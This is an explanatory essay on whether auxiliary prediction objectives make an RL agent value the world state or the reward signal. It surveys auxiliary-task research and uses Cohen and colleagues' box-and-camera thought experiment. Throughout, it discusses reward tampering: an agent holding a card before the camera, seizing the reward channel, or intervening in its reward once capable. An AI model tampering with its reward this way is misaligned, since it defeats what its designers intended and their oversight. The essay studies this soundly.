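# Auxiliary world-state prediction and what an agent's learned values attach to

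## The question: values about the world or about the reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a program learns, largely by trial and error, to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. Its designers usually use this number as a stand-in for something they want, such as an orderly warehouse or a won game. Many of these programs also learn to predict what their surroundings will do next, which gives them something to learn from even when reward is scarce. It is an open question whether learning to predict leads a program to value the state of the world its designers wanted, or whether it still values the number.

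### Agents, observations and rewards

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes a loop between an agent (the program that learns) and its environment (everything the agent acts on). At each step the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule that selects its next action based on what it currently knows.

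The state of the environment is its full condition at a given moment. An observation depends on the state but usually carries only part of it, and noise may corrupt even that part. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it. A picture of a door could come from many places in the maze, and the right action may differ between them. Most problems outside games involve this kind of partial observation, but in some problems the agent observes the full state, as when a chess program sees the whole board, and textbooks then use one letter for both.

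So the agent has to keep an internal state, a running summary of what it has seen and done. In Murphy's description, the agent updates this summary in two steps. It predicts its next internal state from its current one and the action it is taking, then corrects the prediction with the new observation. When observations are large, as images are, an encoder first compresses them into a shorter list of numbers, called features, which together form the agent's representation. A decoder can also try to reconstruct the next observation from the predicted internal state, which Murphy notes can be a useful training signal.

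Then there is reward, a number r that arrives at each step. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach rewards sooner. The value function gives the agent's expected return from a given state under its policy. In a neural network, the last layers, called the value head, estimate this return from the representation. Some methods pick the action with the highest estimated value. Others train a policy directly and use the value estimate only to guide the training.

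Murphy describes two sources of reward. In his opening picture, the agent computes reward internally by comparing its internal state with a goal. In the standard formal model, the environment sends the reward, with a probability that depends on the state and the action. Everyday descriptions also give the reward a meaning. *Part 1*, OpenAI's introductory page on the field's key concepts, describes reward as a number indicating "how good or bad the current world state is". This is a natural interpretation for a designer, but the agent receives the number without it.

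OpenAI defines a state as a complete description of the world, which includes the sensors, cables and computer memory that deliver the reward. Here, "world state" has a narrower meaning, the condition of the environment that the designers meant the reward to measure. "Reward signal" means the number the agent receives, together with the physical process that delivers it.

### The box and the camera

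*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses a thought experiment to separate values about the world from values about the reward signal. It analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the example at length in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

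In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between zero and one that represents how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right by stipulation, so the designers can't have picked a poor measure, such as economic output when they cared about welfare. An agent should learn how its actions change the number and then act to raise it. To get the number into the computer, the designers point a camera at the box, a program recognises the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Cohen remarks that an economic data terminal and an internet connection would do just as well as a box and a camera. Any scheme of this kind needs some physical system to carry the correct number to the agent.

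The agent can explain its past reward in at least two ways. One hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is far from the agent's own computation. Another is that reward equals the number the camera records, which he calls the proximal model. There are other proximal candidates later in the process, such as the number sent along the wire after the digit-recognition program has run. The names come from an old philosophical puzzle about why a thought is about a distant object and not about the sensory stimulation the object causes. Below, "distal reading" means taking past reward as reward for the world state, and "proximal reading" means taking it as reward for the signal itself.

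As long as nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have been equal at every step, and the readings fit the record equally well. They fit it perfectly, in fact. A little probability theory makes clear how complete the tie is. Write D for the whole record of actions, observations and rewards. By Bayes' rule,

P(proximal | D) / P(distal | D) = [P(D | proximal) / P(D | distal)] × [P(proximal) / P(distal)].

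Both readings assign the same probability to everything in D, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and training leaves the odds unchanged, no matter how many more examples of the same kind are added. Cohen and colleagues describe the reward as a message about something in the world, and say the agent may conclude that sending the message was itself what pleased the designers.

To distinguish the two readings, someone has to make the number on the box differ from the number the camera records. Cohen does this with a piece of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.3. The agent can do useful work that raises the box's number to 0.6, or it can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

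| Option | Box shows | Camera sees | Worth on the distal reading | Worth on the proximal reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the useful work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hold up the card | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

An agent with the distal reading does the work, while an agent with the proximal reading holds up the card. Holding up the card is a small act of reward tampering, because it changes the process that delivers reward but leaves the world as it was. A separating case is a situation like this one, in which the reward signal does not match the world state and the two readings lead to different actions.

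Designers could try to separate the two readings in the training data by covering the camera now and then and pressing a button that means "ignore this one". Cohen's interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested something close to this. He replied that the agent gets no valid reward while the button is down, so those moments can't refute the hypothesis that reward is the camera's number whenever the button is up. The proximal reading still fits the data with that condition added, but it is now a little more complicated than the distal reading, so a learner that prefers simple hypotheses may lean away from it. Cohen thought one might be able to push this a long way, until the agent no longer entertained the proximal reading at all, and said he would like to see people work out whether that is reasonable.

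Cohen's chess example shows the same preference arising without any help from the designers. For a program that plays chess, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that mentions planet Earth, a computer and a simulated game on it. Cohen expects even a very capable chess agent to take the simple hypothesis for granted. He does not expect the same of an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers, since for that agent the longer hypothesis adds almost no complexity. If the reward data fit both readings equally well, then whatever else shapes the learner determines which one it adopts, and the question becomes what a designer can do about that.

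### The proposal

One suggestion is to make the agent predict the world as well. Engineers can do this with an auxiliary prediction objective, an extra training loss that the network has to reduce using the same representation that feeds its value head, or with a world model, a learned predictor of how the environment changes with the agent's actions. To predict well, the network needs features that describe where things are, what moves them, and, in Cohen's example, what makes the number on the box rise. These features are then already available to the value head. If training can attach value to them more easily than it can build a special feature for the camera's number, the agent may learn the distal reading without any change to the reward data. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because the camera is also in the room, and an agent that predicts the room well will predict the camera too.

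### Features, value estimates and behaviour

"The agent's values are about the world" can mean at least three things, and people often mistakenly treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the agent's features contain the world state. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small separate model trained to recover some fact about the environment from those features. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether any other part of the agent uses it. If the box and the camera always agree in the data, a probe that recovers "the number" might be recovering either the box's number or the camera's.

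Then there is a claim about value estimates, namely that the estimate depends on the world state. A toy case shows what this adds. Let x be a feature for the number on the box, which the agent has worked out from everything else it knows about its surroundings, and let y be a feature for the number in the camera image. Suppose the value head computes a weighted sum,

V = a·x + b·y.

In training, x and y are always equal, so any pair of weights with a + b = 1 fits the data exactly. With a = 0 and b = 1, the representation contains the world state, but the value estimate does not depend on it. With a = 1 and b = 0, the estimate depends only on the box. Training performance is the same in both cases, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing x while holding y fixed and checking whether the estimate changes.

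The strongest claim is that the agent chooses actions for their effect on the world state, even when a different action would produce a higher signal. This does not follow from the claim about value estimates, because an estimate can depend partly on the world state and still rank the action with the higher signal first. Suppose a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 in the card example, so that the estimate depends on the box. The useful work scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6, while holding up the card scores 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.72, so the agent holds up the card. The weight on the box would have to exceed 4/7, or about 0.57, for the agent to prefer the work here, and a larger number on the card would raise that threshold.

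(A real network does not add up two tidy features, and it need not hold the two readings as explicit hypotheses in the way that Cohen's idealised agent does. The toy case shows only that the three claims can come apart. It gives no indication of which weights a given training method will find.)

Only a separating case tests the claim about behaviour. Where box and camera agree, an agent that pursues the box and an agent that pursues the camera's number do the same things, however long anyone watches them. A separating case is a fair test only if the agent can take both options and has some grasp of what each would do. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example in which the designers want an apricot on a plate and signal their approval with a reward button. They intend putting a real apricot on the plate to be the agent's only effective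 way to get the rewarding percept. A more capable agent can also alter the link between the button and what it senses, or take control of the channel itself. If a weak agent delivers apricots and leaves the button alone, it may value apricots, or it may never have found out that it could tamper with the button.

An experimenter who wants to know what training has already instilled must look at the agent's first choice, before the reward for that choice changes the agent. When the card goes up, the agent receives the camera's number as its reward, because the designers wired the system that way. An agent that keeps learning during the test will find that the proximal reading predicted this reward correctly and the distal reading did not. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would run this experiment on its own initiative and then intervene in its reward.

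## How a prediction loss changes the features a value function reads

Adding a prediction objective to an agent changes how its encoder learns. The value head still learns from reward alone, so prediction can affect the agent's values only through the features the value head reads.

### One training step

The encoder's features now feed two heads, the value head and a prediction head, which computes a guess about something else, such as the next observation. Once the next step's data arrive, the training program computes a loss for each head, which measures how far its output was from its target. The total loss, in the form that *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, is

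L = L_RL + β·L_aux,

where L_RL is the loss on the main task (here, the value loss), L_aux is the prediction loss, and β is a weight that the designer sets. In latent self-prediction the target is the agent's own next list of features. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the squared distance between the predicted features and the ones the encoder actually produces a step later.

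The program then computes the gradient of L, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce L. The value head's parameters affect only L_RL and the prediction head's parameters affect only L_aux, so each head learns from its own loss. The encoder's parameters affect both losses, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients from each.

Suppose the encoder produces a single feature, currently 0.5. The value head multiplies it by 0.8 and outputs 0.4, but its target is 1.0. The prediction head multiplies it by −1 and outputs −0.5, but its target is −0.2. If each loss is half the squared error, the value loss pushes the feature up in proportion to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the prediction loss pushes it down in proportion to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. With the prediction loss weighted by β, the total push is 0.48 − 0.3β. The feature rises at β = 1, doesn't change at β = 1.6, and falls at any higher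 β, even though the value loss alone would raise it. The push on the value head's weight at this step is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for any β.

When β is near zero, the encoder learns almost entirely from the value loss, and the prediction head has to use whatever features result. One parameter sweep in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) included a network that had the extra heads but gave their loss a weight of zero. When β is very large, the encoder learns almost entirely from prediction, and the value head has to fit reward using features that reward hardly shaped. Some researchers block the value loss's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so that only prediction trains it. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work in which predicting random features of the observations improved the representation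 even with this gradient blocked.

The prediction loss and the value loss can compete for the same features. Dabney, Barreto and colleagues write in *The Value-Improvement Path* that UNREAL, a 2017 agent that also learned to control the pixels on its screen, needed close tuning of this trade-off. In the experiments in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes a design that puts a small extra network between the shared features and the self-prediction target, so that the prediction loss constrains the features less.

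The agent doesn't need the prediction head after training. From then on, the prediction objective affects the agent only through the encoder it helped train and the value head that was trained on the encoder's features.

### What value learning picks up without any help

To see what a prediction loss adds, it helps to know what the value loss does by itself. Theorists usually simplify the value head to a weighted sum and write

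V = Φw,

where Φ is a table with one row per state and one column per feature, and w is the list of the value head's weights. If the agent only has to estimate the value of one policy, a single feature is enough. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the trivial solution: make the feature equal to the value function and set its weight to 1. So a perfect fit to the value function doesn't require the features to contain anything else about the world.

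What the agent picks up also depends on how it learns, as Lyle and Rowland showed by studying the path that the estimates take during training. They began without features, with one separate value estimate per state. In temporal-difference learning, the agent moves its estimate for a state towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If learning is continuous and averages over chance, the estimates follow

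dV/dt = R + γPV − V,

where R is the expected reward in each state and P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy. The solution is

V(t) = V^π + exp(−t(I − γP))·(V(0) − V^π).

Here V^π is the true value function and I is the identity matrix. The estimates converge to V^π, but different parts of the error shrink at different rates because P is in the exponent. These parts are the eigenvectors of P, patterns over states that one transition step multiplies by a fixed number λ. An error with such a pattern shrinks like exp(−t(1 − γλ)), so errors with λ close to 1 last longest. Their patterns hardly change between a state and the states that usually follow it.

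For example, suppose an agent wanders between two rooms with two squares each. At every step it lands on each square of its current room with probability 0.45 and on each square of the other room with probability 0.05. There is no reward, so every square's true value is 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the value estimates start at 1 for the first square and 0 for the others.

| Estimates | Room 1, square A | Room 1, square B | Room 2, square C | Room 2, square D |
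| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal-difference learning, t = 5 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Monte Carlo learning, t = 5 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By t = 5, temporal-difference learning has grouped the squares by room. The pattern in which all squares have the same value has λ = 1 and fades at a rate of 0.1. The pattern in which one room is high and the other low has λ = 0.8 and fades at a rate of 0.28. Differences between squares in the same room have λ = 0 and fade at a rate of 1, so they are almost gone.

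Monte Carlo learning moves each estimate towards the total discounted reward the agent then received. On average, the estimates follow dV/dt = V^π − V, so every error shrinks at the same rate, as e^(−t). The estimates move in a straight line from their initial values to V^π and pick up no other information about the environment. Temporal-difference learning instead uses the estimate for the next state as part of its target, which ties each state's estimate to those of the states that follow it. Lyle and Rowland conclude that an agent using temporal-difference learning picks up information about how states lead to one another even if it never receives any reward.

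### How the features can stop learning

In a deep network the features and the value head's weights change together. Write δ for the list of temporal-difference errors, one per state, so that δ = R + γPΦw − Φw. Lyle and Rowland derive

dΦ/dt = α·δwᵀ and dw/dt = η·Φᵀδ,

where α and η are the learning rates of the encoder and the value head. The update to each feature is the same list of errors multiplied by that feature's weight. A single value head therefore pushes every feature along the same pattern over states, and it doesn't push a feature with zero weight at all.

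An agent that almost never sees reward should estimate values near zero, which it can do by shrinking w. But w also multiplies the encoder's updates, so the features stop changing once w is close to zero. Lyle and Rowland raise this as a possibility. In their simulations without reward, the features of a network with a single head stayed largely fixed throughout training.

Extra heads help because each one adds its own error pattern and its own weights to the encoder's update. Lyle and Rowland analysed a network with M heads that all predict the same value function from one representation. They gave each head independent random weights from a normal distribution and held those weights fixed throughout training. As M grows without limit, and with the encoder's learning rate scaled down by 1/M, their theorem says that the features follow

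dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ.

The separate value estimates followed this same equation when there was no reward. The features now pick up transition structure in the same way, and their span approaches that of the leading eigenvectors of P. In the example above, two features would come to span the functions that depend only on which room the agent is in.

The features also shrink towards zero under this equation, so the representation can still collapse in practice. If the weights are scaled to be smaller, reward stays in the equation and every feature ends up as a random multiple of V^π, which is the trivial solution again. The transition structure then remains only in the part of the error that has not yet faded. Predicting the same value function many times therefore gives the encoder useful information during learning, but little of it lasts.

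Lyle and Rowland found that random cumulants avoid this. A cumulant is any signal whose future total an agent learns to predict as if it were reward. Each head gets its own random cumulant, and under the same assumptions, each feature becomes the value function of a random reward. These functions depend on how states lead to one another, and they don't vanish when the real reward is zero.

The assumption of fixed heads matters because ordinary agents train their heads along with everything else. Lyle and Rowland let the weights vary in a simulated grid of four rooms with 105 states, 10 features, 20 heads and no reward. Early on, the feature they plotted resembled a smooth pattern, as the theorem would suggest. Later it converged to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, whose sign tends to flip with each step the agent takes. This pattern still reflects the transitions, but it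 is a poor guide to which room the agent is in. Lyle states in her doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), that the theorem depends on restricting how fast the weights change, but adds that similar results hold if the heads learn slowly enough.

### The test on Atari games

The theory suggests that random cumulants should help more than repeated value predictions when reward is rare. To test this, Lyle and Rowland added auxiliary tasks to Double DQN, a standard agent that learns action values, and trained it on five Atari games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q*bert. They also made a harder version of Pong in which the agent never received the −1 reward for conceding a point. Each cumulant was the change in a random network's output between consecutive frames, multiplied by 100, the best of the four scales they tried (1, 10, 100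 and 500). They compared this agent with two that made many predictions of the ordinary value function, and with one that predicted the distribution of returns.

The random-cumulant agent generally did well where reward was sparse, particularly on Montezuma's Revenge. Lyle and Rowland had expected it to do worse on games with frequent rewards, but it improved there too, apart from some instability on Seaquest. They also hid rewards of up to 10, 20 and 25 points in Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q*bert, respectively, to make reward sparse. No agent learned to play these versions reasonably well, so the evidence on sparse reward comes from only two games, Montezuma's Revenge and the altered Pong.

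This evidence is limited to scores. It fits the claim that random cumulants keep the features from collapsing, but the improvement on games with frequent rewards suggests that the cumulants also help in some way the theory doesn't cover.

### Making room for more than one value function

Bellemare and colleagues also analyze auxiliary tasks geometrically, by asking which functions a value head could compute from a given set of features. If an environment has n states, a value function is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. A set of d features defines a flat d-dimensional slice of that space, which contains every function the value head can produce by changing its weights. The best estimate of a value function is the nearest point on the slice. With three states and two features, for example, the slice is a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space, and the head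 can exactly represent only the value functions on that plane.

An encoder that learns from one policy's values only needs features that can represent that policy's value function. Bellemare and colleagues use a harder standard, judging a representation by its worst error over the value functions of all policies. Finding the best representation by this standard looks computationally intractable, so they replace the worst case with an average over a chosen set of value functions, each of which serves as a prediction task. They prove that the best d features then span the set's first d principal components, which are the directions that account for most of the squared size of its value functions. When there are few features, the designer's choice of tasks therefore determines which facts about the environment the representation includes.

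They tested this in a grid of four rooms with 104 states, where reaching one corner earned a reward of 1. They trained networks with 16 features on three kinds of target:

- **One value function.** The features resembled the value function or its negative. They captured roughly how far the agent was from the goal and little else.
- **The value functions of 1,000 random policies.** These features were worse, because almost all such policies avoid the goal.
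- **1,000 "adversarial" value functions.** Each came from a policy that tries to collect reward from some states and to avoid it from others. These features captured rooms, parts of rooms and paths between distant places.

The team then froze the features and trained an agent to reach the goal using them, with 20 random seeds. The agent did not learn a good policy from the single value function's features, even when the network had more of them. The adversarial features performed about as well as those from an established method that builds features from the transition structure. All of these targets used the same reward, so the richer features came from predicting what would happen under different policies. In this experiment, a network could learn about rooms without predicting observations.

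Dabney and colleagues argue that covering every policy is more than an agent needs. As an agent improves, it passes through a sequence of value functions that ends with the best one, and they call this sequence the value-improvement path. An encoder that fits the current value function too closely may be no use for the next. In fact, if all we know is that the features fit the current values perfectly, we can't guarantee that they will represent a later value function any better than the current values themselves would. Auxiliary tasks reduce this kind of overfitting by making the encoder keep features that the current value function doesn't need. (The paper also proves that if features represent the whole path to within an error ε, the agent's eventual shortfall is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 that is 19,800ε, so the bound says more about what matters than about how well a real agent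 will do.)

The experiment covered 57 Atari games with three seeds. Dabney and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million frames and saved its network every 2 million. They then measured how well a weighted sum of one saved network's features could reproduce the value functions of networks up to 15 saves earlier or later. Agents whose features fitted later value functions well also tended to score well in the long run, although the relationship wasn't perfect. The best auxiliary tasks were to predict the values of the agent's past policies or of mixtures of them. Adding the path as an auxiliary task roughly doubled the baseline's mean and median scores.

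Random cumulants did worse than the other auxiliary tasks overall, but they did best on some games where exploration is especially hard. Dabney and colleagues suspect that these tasks help most when reward is sparse, which would fit the results on Montezuma's Revenge. The most successful tasks overall were predictions of the agent's own reward, so a higher score from an auxiliary task is not evidence that the agent has come to value something other than reward. The task may only have made future reward easier to estimate.

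The theorems and the measurements of fit both concern the functions that a value head could compute from its features. In all three analyses, reward is a fixed function of states and actions, and the state can include the camera as well as the box. A slice wide enough to contain the value function for a high number on the box may also contain the one for a high number in the camera image. Prediction can let the value head compute either one, but the value loss still sets w, and these results don't show which one it will select.

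## What different prediction targets put into the representation

What an agent has to predict affects which features its encoder learns. Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) write in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* that, to predict accurately, an encoder has to give different features to states with different targets and similar features to states with the same target. Strictly, only the different features are necessary, because a prediction head can learn to ignore a difference that its target doesn't depend on.

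Cohen's box and camera give a way to compare targets. In one situation the box really shows 1. In another it shows 0.3, and the agent is holding the card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The camera sees a 1 both times, so the reward is the same. If the encoder gives both situations the same features, the value head has to give them the same value, and no choice of weights can produce the distal reading. If the features differ, the value head can learn either reading. (This assumes that the agent has met both situations. An encoder that has never processed an image of the card could treat it either way.)

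### Reward and pixels

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, which adds auxiliary tasks to A3C, an agent that learns a policy and a value estimate together. In one task, reward prediction, a small extra network takes the encoder's features for three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Because rewards are rare in many games, UNREAL drew half of the predictor's training examples from moments just before a non-zero reward. This skew did not distort the agent's value estimates, because the reward predictor was used only to shape the features.

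In a maze where apples earn reward, reward prediction trains the encoder to detect apples. *A Self-Supervised Auxiliary Loss for Deep RL in Partially Observable Settings* (2021) notes that predicting future rewards has also helped models learn how their environments behave. Reward prediction can therefore add facts about the world to the representation, but only those that help predict the reward. In the card test, the reward is the same in both situations, so reward prediction does not train the encoder to distinguish them. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (2023) mentions an argument that reward prediction has an advantage over other auxiliary tasks because it optimises the representation for the agent's actual task. This also biases the features towards the reward signal.

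UNREAL also feeds the current reward directly into the agent's memory at every step, along with the encoded image and the previous action. The value head reads from this memory, so it has access to the reward from the start, whatever the auxiliary tasks do.

UNREAL's other main task is pixel control. The training program divides the central part of the image into a 20 by 20 grid, and the agent learns which actions would most change the pixels in each of the 400 cells. The agent never acts on these extra policies, which serve only to train the shared features. To learn them, the encoder needs information about what the agent can affect, such as how close a wall is and how the view will shift when it turns. Under pixel control, the two situations in the card test have different targets, since lowering the card would change the picture.

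In pixel control, however, the agent learns to control a sensor reading. Jaderberg and colleagues explain the idea with a baby that tries to see as much red as possible, and so learns to pick up red objects, move towards them, or cry until its parents bring one. The baby could also see more red by wearing red-tinted glasses, which would leave the objects around it unchanged. Pixel control gives the encoder detailed information about the room, including ways to interfere with the camera.

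On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person game of mazes and laser tag, UNREAL's best runs averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C alone. UNREAL also needed only about a tenth of the experience to match A3C's best performance. On 57 Atari games, its mean score was 880% of the human score and its median was 250%. But *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the published gains from pixel control, reward prediction and next-state prediction as substantial in some cases and marginal in others.

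### Images and the agent's own features

In observation reconstruction, the network has to output every pixel of the current or next image. Any visible difference between two states therefore affects the loss, including the difference between a box that shows 1 and a box that shows 0.3 with a card in front of it. The target doesn't include reward, so reconstruction pushes the representation toward the state of the world more than reward prediction does.

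Pixel reconstruction does not particularly favour the part of the world that the designers care about. UNREAL's images are 84 by 84 pixels, so an apple of 5 by 5 pixels would cover about 0.35% of the picture. An encoder with room for only a few features can reduce its error more by describing the walls than by describing the apple. Jaderberg and colleagues tried adding reconstruction to A3C on three Labyrinth levels, where walls and floors shimmer and pulse. The agent learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than A3C alone. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better than reconstruction, and pixel control worked best. The researchers suspect that reconstruction puts too much weight on irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects are rarely in view.

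In latent self-prediction, the model predicts features instead of pixels, and the encoder produces both the input and the target. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out an apparent defect in this setup, which is that the prediction is always correct if the features are the same in every state. Designers can guard against this by blocking the gradient through the target, so that the encoder can't reduce the error by changing the target, or by adding a loss that pushes the features of different states apart.

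*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) compares self-prediction with reconstruction in a simplified setting with linear networks, a fixed policy and a prediction head that learns much faster than the encoder. Under further conditions on the transitions, self-prediction tends towards the eigenvectors of the transition matrix P with the largest eigenvalues, which are the patterns over states that persist longest. Reconstruction settles on the leading singular vectors of P, which are the directions that best compress the matrix. The singular vectors are the better features if the agent knows nothing about the reward in advance. When P is symmetric, both methods find the same features.

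Both can go wrong when the environment contains distractions, things that change over time but have no bearing on reward. Voelcker and colleagues model a distraction as a second process that runs alongside the main one without affecting it. The eigenvalues of the combined process are the products of the eigenvalues of its parts. Take the agent from the previous section that wanders between two rooms, where the difference between the rooms had an eigenvalue of 0.8. Add a lamp that switches on or off with probability 0.025 at each step, which gives it an eigenvalue of 1 − 2 × 0.025 = 0.95. The leading patterns are now:

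| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- |
| The same everywhere | 1 |
| Lamp on or off | 0.95 |
| Room 1 or room 2 | 0.8 |
| Lamp and room combined | 0.76 |

With only two features, either method uses one for the constant pattern and the other for the lamp, so neither feature encodes which room the agent is in. If only room 1 gives a reward, the value head cannot represent the value function, even though the features predict the world as well as any two features can.

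The two targets behave differently once the value loss also trains the encoder. Voelcker and colleagues prove that self-prediction and temporal-difference learning can share a resting point at which the value error is zero. In the lamp example, this is the pair made up of the constant pattern and the room. Those two features predict their own next values without any help from the lamp, so self-prediction has nothing left to correct. Reconstruction still has to account for the lamp, because the lamp is in the picture whatever the features are. In a case like this one, the theory says that no resting point of the combined loss minimises the value error. (The result for self-prediction shows that a good resting point exists, but not that training will reach it.)

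This would explain why self-prediction did better than reconstruction in earlier experiments, even though reconstruction should have done better in theory. The theoretical analyses covered prediction alone, while most experiments combined it with value learning. Voelcker and colleagues tested the explanation on MinAtar, a set of five small games modelled on Atari, with 30 random seeds for each agent.

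| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction and value learning both train the encoder | Self-prediction did better than reconstruction in three of the five games |
| Prediction alone trains the encoder | Reconstruction did much better; self-prediction learned no relevant features in several cases |
| A random matrix scrambles the image | All agents suffered badly; self-prediction recovered more of its performance in two games |
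| Random noise appears alongside the image | Self-prediction had a small advantage in some games |
| Two copies of another game, Freeway, run alongside the image | Neither target had a clear advantage, and several agents learned nothing |

The first two results fit the theory. The last fits less well, because self-prediction should have helped most with structured distractions. Seaquest, the game with the rarest rewards, was also an exception. Reconstruction worked far better there when it was the only loss training the encoder than when the value loss trained it too.

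Given these results, it is risky to infer from a high score that a prediction target has made the features represent the world. In the theory, self-prediction works well alongside a value loss because its features can shift to represent whatever the reward depends on. Reconstruction keeps the features representing what is visible, even where this reduces reward. A designer who picks the target with the best score may therefore pick the one that lets reward shape the features most.

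More recent results are also uneven. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* tested self-prediction on more than 30 robot-control tasks and found only a small effect overall, though the effect was larger when each update used fewer samples. The method is on-policy, so it learns only from data its current policy has collected. The paper conjectures that self-prediction helps the value network retain information when reward is uninformative, but may interfere when reward is informative enough by itself.

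### Facts that the designers label

In a simulator, designers can look up facts about the state and train the network to predict them. Mirowski and colleagues (2016) trained agents in navigation tasks to predict depth, the distance to whatever the agent sees. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, Lample and Chaplot (2016) found that it helped to predict internal facts about a shooting game, such as whether an enemy was on the screen. Another possible target is semantic segmentation, which sorts the pixels of an image by the kind of object they belong to.

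Predicting labels pushes the representation toward the world state more directly than predicting any other target, because the designer chooses which fact the encoder must predict. For the magic box, the label would be the number the box really shows. The two situations in the card test then have labels of 1 and 0.3, so the encoder has to represent them differently.

This works only if the training data include cases where the box and the camera disagree. Otherwise, the labels can't distinguish the two numbers any better than the reward data can. In a simulator, the designer can generate as many blocked cameras as necessary and still label the box correctly. The encoder would then have to represent the box's own number. But if the agent also receives reward in those examples, the reward follows the camera, so training favors a value head that uses the camera's number instead of the box's.

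### Random questions about what actions would do

Zheng and colleagues asked whether designers need to choose the targets at all. They generated predictions at random, each about how some feature of the image would change if the agent took a particular sequence of actions and then returned to its policy.

In a small experiment, an agent moves at random in a 7 by 7 room and receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a certain square in the top row. The encoder learns only from predicting touch, a signal that equals 1 when a wall blocks the agent's move and 0 otherwise. The value head learns from the reward, but its gradient never reaches the encoder.

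When the encoder learned to predict only the discounted total of future touches, the value estimates were poor because they were symmetrical across the room, like the touches, while the reward is not. Predicting the result of each of the four possible moves gave much better estimates, because it separates corners, edges and the middle of the room. With predictions three moves deep, the error in the value estimates fell to zero. Three moves are enough because, in a row of seven squares, the agent can hit a wall within three moves from every square except the middle one, and the direction and number of moves identify the square. The encoder had learned the agent's exact position from predictions about walls, so the value head could learn the value function for a reward that was not part of those predictions.

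For Atari games, Zheng and colleagues divided the image into 16 patches and computed a random feature of each. The network predicted changes in these features for action sequences up to eight steps long, a total of 528 predictions in a game with four actions. In tests on six games, one-step predictions did worst in every game, and predictions that depended on the agent's actions consistently did better than those that did not.

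They then trained agents in which the main task sent no gradient to the encoder. Across 49 Atari games, these agents outperformed A2C, a close relative of A3C, which learned its features from reward. The same restriction did not work for the other auxiliary tasks they tested, including pixel control. On 12 first-person tasks in DeepMind Lab, the restricted agents matched A2C's final performance.

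Here the main task's reward does not shape the features, but the agent earns reward as effectively as one whose features are shaped by it. An agent's features can therefore come entirely from predicting what it sees, while its values come entirely from the reward signal. The random predictions also don't favor the state of the game over anything else on the screen. Many Atari games display the score, so a patch that covers the digits supplies prediction targets just as a patch that covers the player does, and the policy and value layers can use features learned from either.

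### Moving the goal

*Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) looks more closely at how prediction rearranges the features. Its agent learns action values in an 8 by 8 grid. The agent starts on a random square and has to find a hidden reward, using an image that shows its own position but not the reward's. An encoder compresses the image into ten features. One network computes action values from these features, and another predicts how they will change after an action.

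One study compared three agents. The first learned only from the value loss. The second had an extra loss that pushed apart the features of randomly chosen pairs of states. The third used both losses and also predicted its next features. All three could learn the task if the network was large enough, but the predicting agent reached the maximum score in the fewest training steps and coped better with a smaller representation. Pushing states apart without prediction did not give the same benefit, so the improvement came from more than keeping the states distinct.

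Plots of the features showed that the same grid was arranged differently under each of three training objectives. With the value loss alone, the representation expanded around the rewarded states. Training that pushed states apart spread them evenly, but their positions only weakly reflected which squares were neighbours. With prediction, the representation followed the layout of the environment.

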